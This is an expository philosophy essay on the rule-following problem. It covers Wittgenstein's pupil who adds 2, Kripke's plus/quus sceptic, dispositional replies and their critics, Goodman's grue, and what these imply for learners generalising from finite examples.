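# Whether past use fixes the meaning of a word or rule, and what this implies for learning from examples

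## Why finite past use leaves new cases open

The rule-following problem in the philosophy of language is about how the past use of a word or rule, meaning the finitely many occasions so far on which people have applied it, could settle what is correct in an unlimited number of new cases. English speakers have applied the word "horse" to only finitely many animals, and children learn to add from a few hundred sums. Yet we assume that "horse" is already true or false of animals nobody has come across, and that two numbers nobody has ever added already have a correct sum. Does past use settle these new cases, and if not, does anything else?

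A word's meaning, like a rule, determines which new applications are correct before anyone makes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates this with a series. Someone who writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 under the rule "add 2" goes on correctly with 12, 14, 16 and incorrectly with 13, 19, 20. Similarly, someone who means blue by "blue" applies the word correctly to an American postbox and incorrectly to a ripe tomato. A word's extension is everything it is true of, including cases nobody has met. The extension of a function such as addition is the complete list of its inputs with their outputs, so it contains the triple (57, 68, 125) and infinitely many others. *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian 1989) makes the same point without numbers. If I mean horse by "horse", there is no end of truths about where the word would be correct,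 on Alpha Centauri as much as in Imperial Armenia.

### The pupil who adds 2

The best-known case is in section 185 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil has learnt, by the usual tests, to write out the natural numbers. His teacher then trains him to write other series on command, such as the natural numbers at "+1" and the even numbers at "+2". He passes exercises that run up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue "+2" past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

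The pupil is sincere and paying attention. When the teacher objects, he does not understand, because he thought this was what he was meant to do. Or he points to the series and says that he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands the order, together with the explanations, as we would understand the order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000. He compares the pupil to someone who responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip to the wrist.

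The teacher can try to correct the pupil with more examples, writing out 1002, 1004, 1006, and this may work. But the new examples stop somewhere too, and the pupil may now have learned a rule that changes at 2000. Earlier in the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks how far a pupil must continue a series correctly before we may say he has mastered it, and answers that nobody can state a limit.

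The difficulty is a matter of arithmetic and has little to do with odd pupils. In the *Blue Book* of 1933–34 Wittgenstein imagines a learner who has to square 1, 2, 3, 4 and writes 1, 4, 9, 16. *The Paradox in PU § 201*, an essay on the sources of his argument, quotes his comment: the result accords with the rule of squaring, but also with any number of other rules, and no more with one than with another. It is easy to write one of the others down:

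f(n) = n² + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

When n is 1, 2, 3 or 4, one of the brackets is zero, so f(n) is n². At n = 5 the extra term is 24, so the rule gives 49, whereas squaring gives 25. Multiplying the extra term by a suitable constant can make the fifth value any number without changing the first four. A longer run of examples only requires more brackets, so however many examples the teacher provides, some rival rule fits them all.

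### Stating the rule

Wittgenstein argues that stating the rule does not settle how the pupil should continue. The teacher may say he meant that the pupil should always write the next number but one after the number he has just written, but what follows from that sentence at any given point is the very thing in dispute. The pupil can sincerely accept the sentence and still hold that the next number but one after 1000 is 1004. If the teacher then explains "next but one" in other words, the pupil has to apply those words too.

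A mental picture, like a sentence, can be applied in more than one way. Suppose that on hearing "cube" I picture a drawing of a cube. A triangular prism does not seem to fit the drawing, but the *Philosophical Investigations* points out that it does under a suitable method of projection. I might then add the method of projection to my mental picture, as a diagram with lines running from one cube to another, but that diagram can also be applied in more than one way. Similarly, I can use more algebra to write down how to apply an algebraic formula, but that algebra also has to be applied. In this regress of interpretations, each statement of how to take the last one can itself be taken in several ways. Wittgenstein writes that every interpretation "hangs in the air" together with what it interprets.

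The teacher can also say that he already knew, when he gave the order, that 1002 should come after 1000. Wittgenstein lets him say this. But the teacher was not thinking of that step at the time, and even if he was, he was not also thinking of the step from 100034 to 100036. He can truthfully claim that if someone had asked him, he would have answered "1002". Philosophers call this a disposition, meaning what a speaker or system would do in given circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. Wittgenstein does not doubt that the teacher had this disposition. Much of the later literature is about whether dispositions can settle what examples and statements leave open.

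In section 201, Wittgenstein sums up the problem as a paradox: "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because we can interpret the rule so that any course of action accords with it. For any number the pupil writes after 1000, one reading of "+2" makes it right and another makes it wrong. If we have only readings to go on, calling his answer right or wrong means nothing, and Wittgenstein concludes that there would be "neither accord nor conflict here".

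In the same section, he goes on to say that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, because there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation and that shows itself, from case to case, in what we call following the rule or going against it. Philosophers disagree about how much this reply achieves. The regress itself establishes only that a further sentence, formula or picture cannot, taken alone, do what the first one failed to do.

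### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke, the American philosopher and logician, gave the problem its modern form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He offered the argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke", without vouching for it as scholarship or as the truth. Suppose that every number a certain speaker has ever added was smaller than 57. (The figure is arbitrary. Any finite speaker has some largest number so far, and the example can use that one.) The speaker now meets 68 + 57 for the first time and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that the answer should have been 5, because what the speaker meant by "+" all along was a different function, quus:

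x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Quus is an odd function but a perfectly definite one, with exactly one output for every pair of numbers. Set beside plus, it looks like this:

| Problem | Answer under plus | Answer under quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 + 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 55 + 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 |

The first three rows represent all the sums the speaker has ever done. Both numbers in each sum are below 57, so every answer the speaker gave is correct under both plus and quus. The two functions give different answers only for the new case.

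The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two senses in which "125" might be the correct answer to "68 + 57". In the arithmetical sense, it is correct because 125 is the sum of the two numbers. In the metalinguistic sense, it is correct only if "+", as the speaker used it, meant addition. The sceptic questions only the metalinguistic sense and accepts that the speaker remembers and calculates correctly, so redoing the sum more carefully does not answer the challenge.

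The speaker also cannot appeal to an earlier decision about this particular sum, since there was none. The speaker always meant to apply the same function as before, but had only a finite number of examples of it. "But who is to say what function this was?" Kripke asks, in a passage Sider sets out in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*. The same problem arises if competent adders follow a general instruction they have learnt, rather than extrapolate from examples. Suppose the instruction is to count out two heaps of the given sizes, push them together and count the result. The speaker has also applied the word "count" only finitely often, so the sceptic can propose that it meant something that agrees with counting except when a heap was formed by combining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more items. Boghossian argues that moving the instruction from paper into the mind doesn't help, because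 a thought can guide use only if it has a definite content, and the sceptic can question that content too.

The same construction works for ordinary words. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, recounts Kripke's example of "tabair", a word that applies to chairs at the foot of the Eiffel Tower and to tables everywhere else. If a speaker has never been to the tower, everything they have correctly called a "table" was also a tabair. When the speaker first sees a table at the foot of the tower with a chair beside it, the word "table" applies to the table if they meant table by it, but to the chair if they meant tabair. The speaker presumably never thought of the Eiffel Tower when learning the word, so no past instruction covers this case.

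Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion wild and has no doubt that it is false, but he argues that something must then make it false. Quus and tabair may seem too contrived to be what a speaker means, as may Nelson Goodman's colour word "grue". That reaction is the start of an answer, but it needs an argument to support it.

### Two questions

Suppose a teacher seals a formula in an envelope and shows the class the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8. More than one formula fits these numbers, so the class can't tell which one is in the envelope, though opening it would settle the question. This is underdetermination, where there is a fact about which meaning or rule holds, but the available evidence fits more than one. Indeterminacy means there is no such fact, so no amount of evidence could settle the question.

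Boghossian gives the clearest reason for thinking that Kripke's story is about more than underdetermination, or a speaker's inability to prove what he meant. An ordinary sceptic about knowledge points to the limits of our access to the facts, but Kripke's sceptic grants the speaker complete knowledge of his own behavioural, mental and physical history. If even someone who knew all of that could not find what made him mean plus rather than quus, ignorance could not be the explanation, and we would have to conclude that there was nothing to find. The sceptic speaks of past meaning only because the two parties need a language in which to argue, but if there was no fact about what "+" meant then, there is none about what it means now.

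Hannah Ginsborg, in the volume that Verheggen edits, disputes this account of the argument and holds that knowledge is essential to it. On her reading, the sceptic challenges my confidence that "125" fits my earlier uses of "+". If I do not know how to go on from those uses, I do not understand the sign, and so mean nothing by it. Alexander Miller replies that the talk of knowledge is a dramatic device that the argument does not need. On both readings, the argument ends in a claim about whether there is such a thing as meaning.

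Finite past use alone does not establish that claim. Nobody disputes that past sums fit both plus and quus, since quus is defined so that they do. Indeterminacy follows only if nothing else singles out plus either, which is why Kripke goes on to examine a series of other candidate facts. The result also depends on which kinds of fact are considered. Boghossian himself concludes that meaning is real and does not reduce to facts of other kinds, and on that view a search confined to behaviour, dispositions and mental images could not have found it.

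This doubt resembles David Hume's doubt about induction and is easily mistaken for it. Hume asked what entitles us to expect that nature will go on as it has so far. In his case we at least know what we are predicting, and we will find out tomorrow whether we were right. With the pupil, we may know exactly what he will write after 1000 and still not know whether it is what the order required, or find that there is no fact of the matter.

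A hypothesis is a candidate rule that a learner, such as the pupil, might adopt on the strength of its examples. Plus and quus are two hypotheses about "+". Since the examples fit both, something else must lead a learner to one of them. Researchers on learning call this the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis over others that fit its examples equally well. Bias in this sense is not a fault, because a learner without any would have no way to go on at all. Nor does the learner need to compare hypotheses and choose. Wittgenstein insists that although the start of a series can be interpreted in various ways, it does not follow that the person continuing it ever doubted how to do so; their reasons soon run out, and then they act without them. The teacher and his pupil saw the same numbers but have different biases, which explains why they write different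 things after 1000 but leaves open what, if anything, makes the teacher right.

Several kinds of evidence are relevant here, but they address different questions. Only philosophical argument directly addresses indeterminacy, the question of whether any fact about a speaker, a community or the world could single out plus. The history of words provides real cases in which past use left something open and speakers later went one way. These cases can show that speakers had not settled the matter earlier, but whether their later choice determines what the word had meant before is a question for philosophical argument. Theorems about learning establish what a finite set of examples can guarantee once we have specified the hypotheses and the bias. Experiments on people show which continuations they favour and how far they agree. Experiments on neural networks (computer programs that adjust many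 internal weights until their outputs fit a set of examples) can show the same for a learner whose examples the experimenter controls. Either kind of experiment could show that a learner went on with plus, which is evidence about its bias, but this would not establish that the examples required plus.

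## Kripke's thought experiment and the appeal to dispositions

Kripke's sceptic grants the speaker perfect memory and full access to his own past, then asks what in that past made "+" mean plus and not quus. The speaker may cite any kind of fact, with "no limitations, in particular, no behaviorist limitations" (Kripke, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Kripke then argues by elimination, considering at least ten candidates, by the same encyclopedia's count, and rejecting them all. The speaker's dispositions have attracted far more discussion than most of the others, because they are the natural candidate once past use fails to settle the meaning.

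### What an answer has to do

Kripke puts two conditions on an answer. The first is that it must identify a fact that settles the extension of "+" for every pair of numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the extensionality condition, and almost nobody disputes it. *The Individual Strikes Back* (Blackburn 1984) argues that no philosopher can seriously deny the difference between correct and incorrect application, because without it words would be mere noise.

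The fact must also show why the speaker should say 125. Kripke writes that the fact must somehow contain the directions for each case, because otherwise the sceptic can still claim that 125 is an arbitrary answer. This is the normativity condition, and there is much less agreement about it.

Many commentators take the "should" to express an obligation that comes with meaning. If "+" means plus, then I have a reason to answer 125 whatever I happen to want. Philosophers call such an ought categorical. Other considerations can still outweigh it, such as a threat of violence if I say "125". A hypothetical ought depends on a wish, as when I should answer 125 if I want to say something true. If meaning brings categorical oughts with it, a theory that explains meaning by dispositions faces an immediate problem, because no amount of information about what I would say seems to establish what I ought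 to say.

Daniel Whiting has defended the view that meaning is normative in a series of papers since 2007. He holds that a word's meaning permits speakers to apply it correctly and obliges them not to apply it incorrectly, though other considerations can defeat both the permission and the obligation. Anandi Hattiangadi argues against this view, as do Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss in joint work. They accept that words have conditions of correct application. Guardo (2021) points out in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* that no one in this debate has much trouble with hypothetical oughts. ("Kripkenstein" is the usual nickname for Wittgenstein as Kripke presents him.) The dispute is about whether any categorical oughts follow. Suppose I call a ripe tomato "blue" to deceive you. I have used the word incorrectly, because it isn't true of the tomato, but an opponent of normativity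 can say that I did wrong only by deceiving you, not by breaking an obligation imposed by the meaning of "blue".

Claudine Verheggen takes a position in between, accepting that the oughts are only hypothetical but holding that they are essential to meaning. Rain is a reason for me to take an umbrella if I want to stay dry, but it would still be rain if nobody minded getting wet. She thinks meaning, unlike rain, could not exist without bearing on what speakers should do.

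Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, doubts that the normativity condition can defeat dispositional accounts of meaning. He is not sure that meaning is normative in any strict sense. Even if our concept of meaning is normative, the property it picks out might still be a disposition. Similarly, a utilitarian can hold that an act is good because it produces the most happiness, while granting that "good" and "produces the most happiness" express different concepts. *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning* adds that neither Kripke nor his followers spelled out the normativity argument in full.

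Boghossian thinks the normativists were close to a good argument. He argues that my meaning plus by "+" explains why I say "125", and also why I am disposed to say it even when I keep quiet. Since nothing can explain itself, he concludes that meaning plus cannot be the same thing as having the disposition. I would not put much weight on this argument by itself, because a defender of dispositions might reply that a broad disposition to give sums explains the narrow disposition to give this one.

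Other philosophers think the normativity condition concerns the speaker's own point of view. José Zalabardo reads Kripke as requiring that speakers decide how to apply a word by consciously engaging with the facts that determine the answer. Crispin Wright wants an explanation of how people know what they mean, usually without inference, even though what they mean has consequences for situations they have never considered. Both demands are hard for a dispositional account to meet, because nobody doing a sum consults their own dispositions first. But the sceptic does not need to win any of these disputes, because the extensionality condition is enough to raise the question of what makes 125 correct, and most candidate answers fail to meet that condition.

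### Past answers, instructions, experiences and abstract objects

The speaker's past answers don't establish that he meant plus, because they fit quus as well. An instruction in his head, "engraved on my mind as on a slate" in Kripke's words, consists of further words or symbols, which the sceptic can reinterpret as he reinterpreted "count". Blackburn gives the example of a speaker who would have insisted yesterday that the sum of two positive numbers is always greater than either of them, and that 57 and 68 are no exception. The sceptic can still ask what the speaker meant by "exception", even though the statement seems to deny outright that he meant quus.

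Kripke argues that even if meaning plus had a particular feel, known by introspection, the feeling would not help. If I felt a slight tingle every time I meant plus, I could not work out from the tingle that the answer to "68 + 57" is 125. A mental image seems more helpful because it at least resembles something, but it still needs a method of application, just as the drawing of a cube did.

The German logician Gottlob Frege held that words express senses, abstract objects that exist independently of anyone's mind and determine what the words refer to. The sense of "+" would determine the addition function, even for sums that nobody will ever do. Kripke objects that even if such senses exist, the speaker has to grasp this one rather than the sense that goes with quus, and grasping it must consist in something about the speaker. Whatever idea or mental state is proposed, the sceptic can ask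 why it amounts to grasping one sense rather than the other.

Kripke also rejects the proposals that plus is the simpler hypothesis and that meaning plus is a primitive state that nothing else explains. Both proposals have since had able defenders.

### What the speaker would have said

Guardo gives an example that makes the appeal to dispositions seem like the obvious next step. Suppose we use the word "karatakai" for the colour of a certain fruit when it is perfectly ripe, and then come across a shade none of us has seen before. We can't tell from our past use of the word whether this shade is karatakai. But each past use came from a much larger set of dispositions, most of which we never had occasion to act on. If we were already disposed to call this shade "karatakai", that disposition could be what makes it correct to do so.

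On the simplest version of the theory, a speaker means plus by "+" if and only if, for any two numbers x and y, he is disposed to answer "x + y" with their sum. This distinguishes plus from quus as Kripke first defined it, even though the speaker's past answers fit both. Before he ever met 68 + 57, he was already disposed to answer "125", whereas someone who meant quus and calculated correctly would have answered "5".

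Kripke's reply has come to be known as the finitude problem. A person's dispositions reach further than his past answers, but they also run out. If the numbers are long enough, he will shrug, or, as Kripke says, die of old age before the questioner has finished the question. Let N be a number too large for the speaker ever to take in, and move the point at which quus departs from plus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than N
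x quus y = 5, otherwise

When the numbers are this large, the speaker is not disposed to answer "5", but he is not disposed to give the sum either. Every answer he would give fits both functions.

Boghossian calls numbers of this size inaccessible. He accepts that exponents let us write enormous numbers briefly, such as 10 to the power of 1,000, but says that there will still be a largest number we can compute with. He adds that we have to define exponents using terms whose meanings are already settled, and those are the terms the sceptic is asking about.

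Blackburn thinks Kripke's idea of a disposition is too narrow. An ordinary glass is brittle, and there are infinitely many places, times and surfaces at which it could break. It would break if it struck a rock on Alpha Centauri, even if scientists tell us that it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, he suggests, we can understand "the answer I would accept" for a huge sum as the answer that would result from repeating, enough times, procedures I am disposed to use. I am not disposed to repeat them that many times, just as the glass can't reach Alpha Centauri. If the sceptic says that I might do something different once the numbers were huge, Blackburn replies that we could say the same of the glass, and that this is just the ordinary doubt about induction.

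The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that Blackburn is not entitled to speak of "procedures", because using a procedure already means following a rule. Unless we assume that the speaker is adding, we can say only that his answers so far fit addition and quaddition equally well.

Boghossian objects that the glass and the speaker are different kinds of case. On Alpha Centauri, the glass would still have the same physical structure, and because of that structure it would break. To answer a question about inaccessible numbers, the speaker would need powers he does not have. The encyclopedia's example is a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain he might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that does not mean he now has the potential to become world champion. Boghossian's own examples are a tortoise, which is not able to overtake a hare just because it could if it were much bigger and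 faster, and a Volkswagen Golf that would overtake a Bentley if it had the power of a Ferrari.

Kripke had already considered enlarging the speaker's brain and said that we have no idea what would happen. The speaker might go mad, or he might start answering according to a quus-like rule. If we stipulate that he could carry out his intentions for large numbers, he would give the sum, but only because we have assumed that he intended addition. Boghossian notes that our ignorance shows only that we cannot yet assert the dispositional theory, which might still be true. The comparison with the tortoise is meant to answer this point. Even if we knew that the speaker with the enlarged brain would give the sum, his dispositions would not be those of the speaker whose meaning we wanted to explain.

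### Machines and parts of the mind

John Heil and C. B. Martin offered a different defence in 1998, arguing that a disposition can be present even when its usual effect would not follow. A fragile glass would not break when dropped if a sorcerer stood ready to make it unbreakable at that moment, but it is still fragile until he casts the spell. Heil and Martin hold that a speaker who has mastered addition is likewise ready to add numbers of any size, including those too large for him to take in. He lacks a separate capacity to take them in, and if he gained it, he would need no further mastery of the rule.

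Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird replied that the sorcerer is outside the glass, whereas the limits on what the speaker can compute are in the speaker. But Boghossian explains a more concrete version of the proposal using a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape that stores symbols, a head that reads and writes them, and a table that specifies what the head does next. The table alone determines which function the machine computes, so a shortage of tape does not change the function. If one part of a person's brain played the role of the table, and other parts the roles of the tape and the head, we could say that he adds but runs out of tape.

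The last of Kripke's candidates that matters here is a machine that embodies the function. Boghossian discusses a very simple one that Edward Stabler devised, a piece of wire. The input is the number of voltage pulses that go in at one end, and the output is the number that come out at the other. As long as the wire conducts, the two numbers are equal, so it seems to compute the function that returns every number unchanged. But a real wire eventually fails. If this one stops conducting after the 57th pulse, we could also regard it as computing a bent function that returns every number below 58 unchanged and gives 0 for every number from 58 onwards.

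Stabler replies that the physics of the wire determines which it is, since the wire would have kept returning the same number if it had continued to work normally. But "normally" here means "as a conductor". Someone could instead specify that such a wire works normally when it conducts 57 pulses and then stops, and a wire that kept going would then be malfunctioning. For a manufactured device, the designer's intentions settle which specification applies. Kripke makes the same point about machines in general, noting that gears slip and wires melt, and that a programmer could build a device that relies on their doing so. A speaker's brain has no designer whose intentions we can consult, and appealing to the speaker's own intentions would raise the original question again. Boghossian doubts that natural selection can take the designer's place, because evolution would not favour any particular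 treatment of numbers that no creature like us will ever handle.

I think the sensible response is that continuing to conduct is a much more natural condition than conducting 57 pulses and then stopping. That may well be right, but it adds naturalness to the account, and the wire's dispositions alone don't require us to count continuing to conduct as normal.

Paul Horwich argues that it is unfair to demand an explanation of how dispositions determine meaning, because explanations have to stop somewhere and may stop here. Boghossian agrees that explanations stop somewhere, but replies that we can still find a particular claim of this kind incredible. He compares it to the claim that our use of the word "bald" fixes an exact number of hairs at which baldness ends.

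### Mistakes

The finitude problem concerns sums too large for anyone to compute, but the error problem arises even with small ones. Suppose a person never carries. Asked for 19 + 19, she adds 9 and 9, writes down the 8 and forgets the 1, adds 1 and 1, and answers "28". We want to say that she means plus and has made a mistake. But if her dispositions determine what she means, then she means a function like addition without carrying, and 28 is the correct value of that function. A theory on which people mean whatever function fits all their answers therefore rules out systematic mistakes.

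One could count only the answers that she would give in good conditions. Kripke replies that some people make the same mistakes even when they are well rested and in a pleasant, uncluttered room. Boghossian adds that good conditions vary with the creature. Jabba the Hutt, the giant slug from *Star Wars*, might do his best arithmetic when short of sleep, under harsh lighting and surrounded by noise. If meaning plus consisted in being disposed to give sums in conditions that suit humans, Jabba could not mean plus, which is implausible.

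These objections apply to the claim that meaning plus is identical with some disposition. A weaker view is that meaning supervenes on dispositions, so that two speakers could not differ in what they mean without differing in their dispositions. On this view, Jabba can mean plus even if his dispositions are quite different from ours. This is why Boghossian attaches most importance to finitude. If none of a speaker's dispositions bear on inaccessible numbers, they leave open whether he means plus or quus, whatever the exact relation between dispositions and meaning.

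Blackburn thinks that the error problem looks serious only because Kripke considers answers one by one. People are disposed to withdraw answers as well as to give them. He proposes that the function I mean is the one that accords with my extended dispositions, which for ordinary sums include the answers I would stand by after checking. On this view, someone who answers "28" but corrects herself when she checks still means plus. Blackburn also thinks that a speaker who followed a bent rule would usually reveal this before reaching the bend. For example, a bricklayer who took the order to add bricks two at a time as "two up to 1,000 and four after that" might protest to the foreman straight away if he can't carry four bricks at once.

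Henry Jackman argued in 2024 for a more general version of this idea. He thinks Kripke's objections assume that each word gets its meaning from one particular disposition to use it, and that they no longer work against the view if all of a speaker's dispositions together determine what all her words mean. The woman who never carries shows why this broader view is attractive. She might count two boxes of 19 eggs, get 38, and agree that something has gone wrong. Then her dispositions with "count", "altogether" and "38" conflict with her disposition to answer "28", and the best overall account of her language may be that she means plus and is bad at it. If she saw no conflict, and went on to pay and charge for eggs using sums like this, it would be less clear that she meant plus.

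I think this is a good answer to the error problem but a much weaker one to the finitude problem. Even taken together, a speaker's dispositions are those of a finite creature. She may be disposed to accept general statements such as "a sum is never smaller than either of the numbers added", which would be false if she meant quus. But the sceptic can reinterpret "never" to cover only accessible numbers, and a holist has to find something in the speaker's other dispositions to rule this out.

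### Warren's theory and its critics

The most detailed recent defence of dispositions is Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020). Guardo gives a careful account of it. Warren begins with finitude. I may have no disposition to answer "3,997" straight off when someone asks me for 1,091 + 2,906, but I am disposed to get there by adding the digits column by column. Now imagine somebody so slow that he would die before he reached the last column of

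714,231,723,055,439 + 231,135,230,349,825.

He is not disposed to work out the whole sum, but he is disposed to carry out each step, such as adding 9 and 5, or adding 3, 2 and the 1 he carried. Warren says that he has a composite disposition to give the correct answer, because the linked steps would produce it. Composite dispositions of this kind extend to numbers of any length without requiring a larger brain.

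To deal with error, Warren restricts which dispositions count. They must be general, so that the speaker gives the answer in the overwhelming majority of relevant situations. The answer must be stable, so that the speaker tends to reach it again when he checks and rechecks. Conditions must also be normal, so that nothing inside or outside the speaker, such as drink, drugs or exhaustion, is interfering with how his mind works. Warren claims that "+" means plus if and only if our dispositions of this kind follow addition. He takes care to define these dispositions without mentioning meaning.

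The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this is either insufficient or circular. Suppose Jones reliably answers with the sum in normal conditions. She may mean plus and be answering correctly, or mean some quus-like function and be answering incorrectly. To exclude the second possibility, we would have to define normal conditions as ones in which she means plus, or at least a function with the same extension, and that would assume what the theory was supposed to explain.

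I think the charge of circularity is a little premature. Warren proposes that meaning plus consists in having these dispositions. If he is right, there is no other possibility to exclude, because no one could have the dispositions without meaning plus, just as nothing could be H₂O without being water. He does need to give a reason to accept this identification, and that is what Guardo's criticism is about.

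In what he calls the Privilege Argument, Guardo asks why the dispositions that Warren selects should determine meaning, rather than the speaker's many others, which include dispositions to give wrong answers when drunk or tired. The speaker has all of these dispositions now, in the actual world. Showing that the selected ones match addition does not answer the question, because it shows only that if they determine meaning, then "+" means what we always thought it did. It is fair to expect an answer from a theory that explains one thing by another. Neuroscientists who identify the storage of general knowledge with certain facts about the neocortex, for example, can point to patients with brain lesions and to brain scans to explain why that area is special.

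Guardo considers three replies that a defender of dispositions could give. The first is that these dispositions are special because they yield the right answers, but on the theory itself the answers are right only because the dispositions are special. The second is that they are the dispositions that the speaker has in ideal conditions. If ideal conditions include a bigger brain, the dispositions belong to a brain that the speaker doesn't have. If they include only a long life and an endless supply of paper and pencils, a person who persistently fails to carry will go on failing to carry. The third reply appeals to the conditions in which people usually speak. In response, Guardo returns to the composite dispositions and argues that they are hardly dispositions at all. To have one is to have a collection of small dispositions out of which a larger one could have been built, much as a person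 can own the bricks for a house without owning a house. If a speaker also has an actual disposition to work through some long sum and get it wrong, it is hard to see why the small dispositions should count for more.

Guardo allows that there may be other replies, and presents the argument as a challenge that has not yet been answered. I find the argument more persuasive than the charge of circularity. One natural reply is that answers given when sober and after checking count because speakers defer to them, withdrawing what they said when drunk rather than what they said when sober. This is close to Blackburn's proposal, and it gives Warren's restrictions a justification they otherwise lack. It does not help with composite dispositions for inaccessible numbers, because nobody ever gets to check those sums.

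Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, goes further and argues that the debate has concentrated too much on new sums. Kripke observes in a footnote that the challenge does not ultimately need the assumption that the speaker has met only finitely many cases. The function grus, for example, gives x + y in the past and 5 from now on. If I meant grus by "+", then "112" is the wrong answer to 56 + 56 today, even if I have given that answer a hundred times before. Even if a community had already done every possible sum, its answers would not rule out that it meant grus.

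According to Guardo, this leaves dispositionalists with a dilemma. If our dispositions are to answer "112" when asked, with no reference to dates, they do not distinguish plus from grus. If they do include dates, so that I am now disposed to answer "112" on my fiftieth birthday, then something in me must represent that birthday, and the sceptic can ask what makes it represent that day rather than another. The second half of the dilemma is doubtful, because a physical system can be disposed to respond differently later, or to respond the same way, without representing time. Some seeds, for example, germinate only after a certain number of cold days, and nobody supposes that anything in the seed represents a date. The argument does show that the sceptic does not need large numbers, so even a complete solution to the finitude problem would not refute him.

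Lane, in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, raises a related difficulty about signs. A disposition to respond to "+" is a disposition to respond to any further instance of the same sign. Dispositionalists therefore assume that it is already settled which new marks and sounds count as the same sign, but settling that looks like another case of the original problem.

Blackburn thinks that dispositions can select the function we mean, and that they must, since a community's dispositions are as finite as an individual's. But he agrees with Kripke that dispositions do not explain what it is to be faithful to a rule one adopted earlier.

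### What elimination can establish

Scott Soames set out Kripke's reasoning in steps. If there was a fact that the speaker meant plus, then it was either primitive or determined by facts of certain other kinds, such as his past calculations, the instructions he followed and his dispositions. On this reasoning it was neither, so there was no such fact. The conclusion follows if the list of other kinds is complete and each rejection is sound.

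Soames accepts neither part as it stands, because he thinks the argument shifts between two senses of "determine". In the first sense, other facts determine what the speaker meant if we could work it out from them by reflection alone. Kripke gives good reasons to think we could not, but he has not shown that meaning isn't primitive in the corresponding sense, that is, impossible to analyse in other terms. In the second sense, other facts determine meaning if they could not have been the same while the meaning was different, whether or not anyone could work this out. Being water depends on being H₂O in this way, although chemists had to discover it. It is plausible that meaning is not primitive in this second sense, but Soames thinks Kripke has given no reason to deny that other facts determine it.

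Boghossian grants that Kripke failed to make these distinctions, and he defends a weaker conclusion. He argues that if naturalistic facts alone determine what we mean, then what we mean is indeterminate. Naturalistic facts, in his sense, are physical and functional facts described without mentioning meaning or thought. Because this conclusion is conditional, unlike the sceptic's, a philosopher can accept it and still hold that we mean plus, provided she denies that naturalistic facts alone determine what we mean.

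Guardo describes Kripke's case as a powerful inductive argument. Each candidate that fails makes it a little more likely that the next will fail too, so it is reasonable to be impressed by the long list of failures. But Kripke's sample is narrow. When he states his first condition, he asks for a fact about the speaker's "mental state", and most of his candidates are things that the speaker did, felt, pictured or would have done. Their failure is little evidence about whether other people's practice, or the way speakers later use the word, could help to determine what it meant.

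Kripke also tests his candidate facts mostly one at a time, and two facts that are each insufficient may be sufficient together. Dispositions rule out the version of quus that differs from plus at 57, but not the version that differs at N. If plus is also more natural than that second version, naturalness is needed only to decide between the functions that dispositions have not ruled out.

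## Whether similarity or simplicity picks out one rule

Many people who hear about quus reply that a speaker who has always added, and who now answers "5", has stopped doing the same thing. On this view, we need not search the speaker's mind for a further fact, because only plus continues his past answers in the same way.

Wittgenstein's pupil also said that he had gone on in the same way, and he had, by the rule that came naturally to him. Wittgenstein remarks in section 225 of the *Philosophical Investigations* that the uses of "rule" and "same" are interwoven. Telling the pupil to do the same at every step won't help him unless he and the teacher already agree on what counts as the same. In the *Nordic Wittgenstein Review Symposium on James R. Shaw's Wittgenstein on Rules* (Bangu, Shaw and colleagues 2025), Hannah Ginsborg has the sceptic suggest that the speaker may always have intended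 to go on in the "quame" way, which means going on in the same way for numbers below 57 and saying "5" otherwise.

So the word "same" helps only if some ways of being the same are better than others. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to say which are better.

### Grue and bleen

Goodman's problem, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), was about prediction. Every emerald anyone has examined has been green, so we expect the next one to be green. Goodman picks a future time, t, and introduces two new colour words. A thing is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. A grue thing does not have to change colour at t. "Bleen" has the same definition with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green. If past emeralds are a guide to future ones, we seem to have equally good reason to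 expect that the first emerald we dig up after t will be grue, and therefore blue.

An obvious objection is that "grue" is a trick word, because its definition mentions a time and the definition of "green" does not. Goodman replied that which definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with.

| When someone first examines the thing | In our words | In grue and bleen words |
|---|---|---|
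| Before t | green | grue |
| Before t | blue | bleen |
| At t or later | green | bleen |
| At t or later | blue | grue |

Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would read the table from right to left. We would have to tell them that a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before t, or if it is bleen and nobody does. For this person, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. Each pair of words can be defined from the other in the same way, so we cannot dismiss "grue" just because of the form of its definition.

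The same thing happens in arithmetic. Give quus a partner, qum:

x qum y = 5, if x and y are both less than 57
x qum y = x + y, otherwise

Then x plus y equals x quus y when both numbers are below 57, and x qum y otherwise. Someone whose basic operations were quus and qum would need a special clause to define plus.

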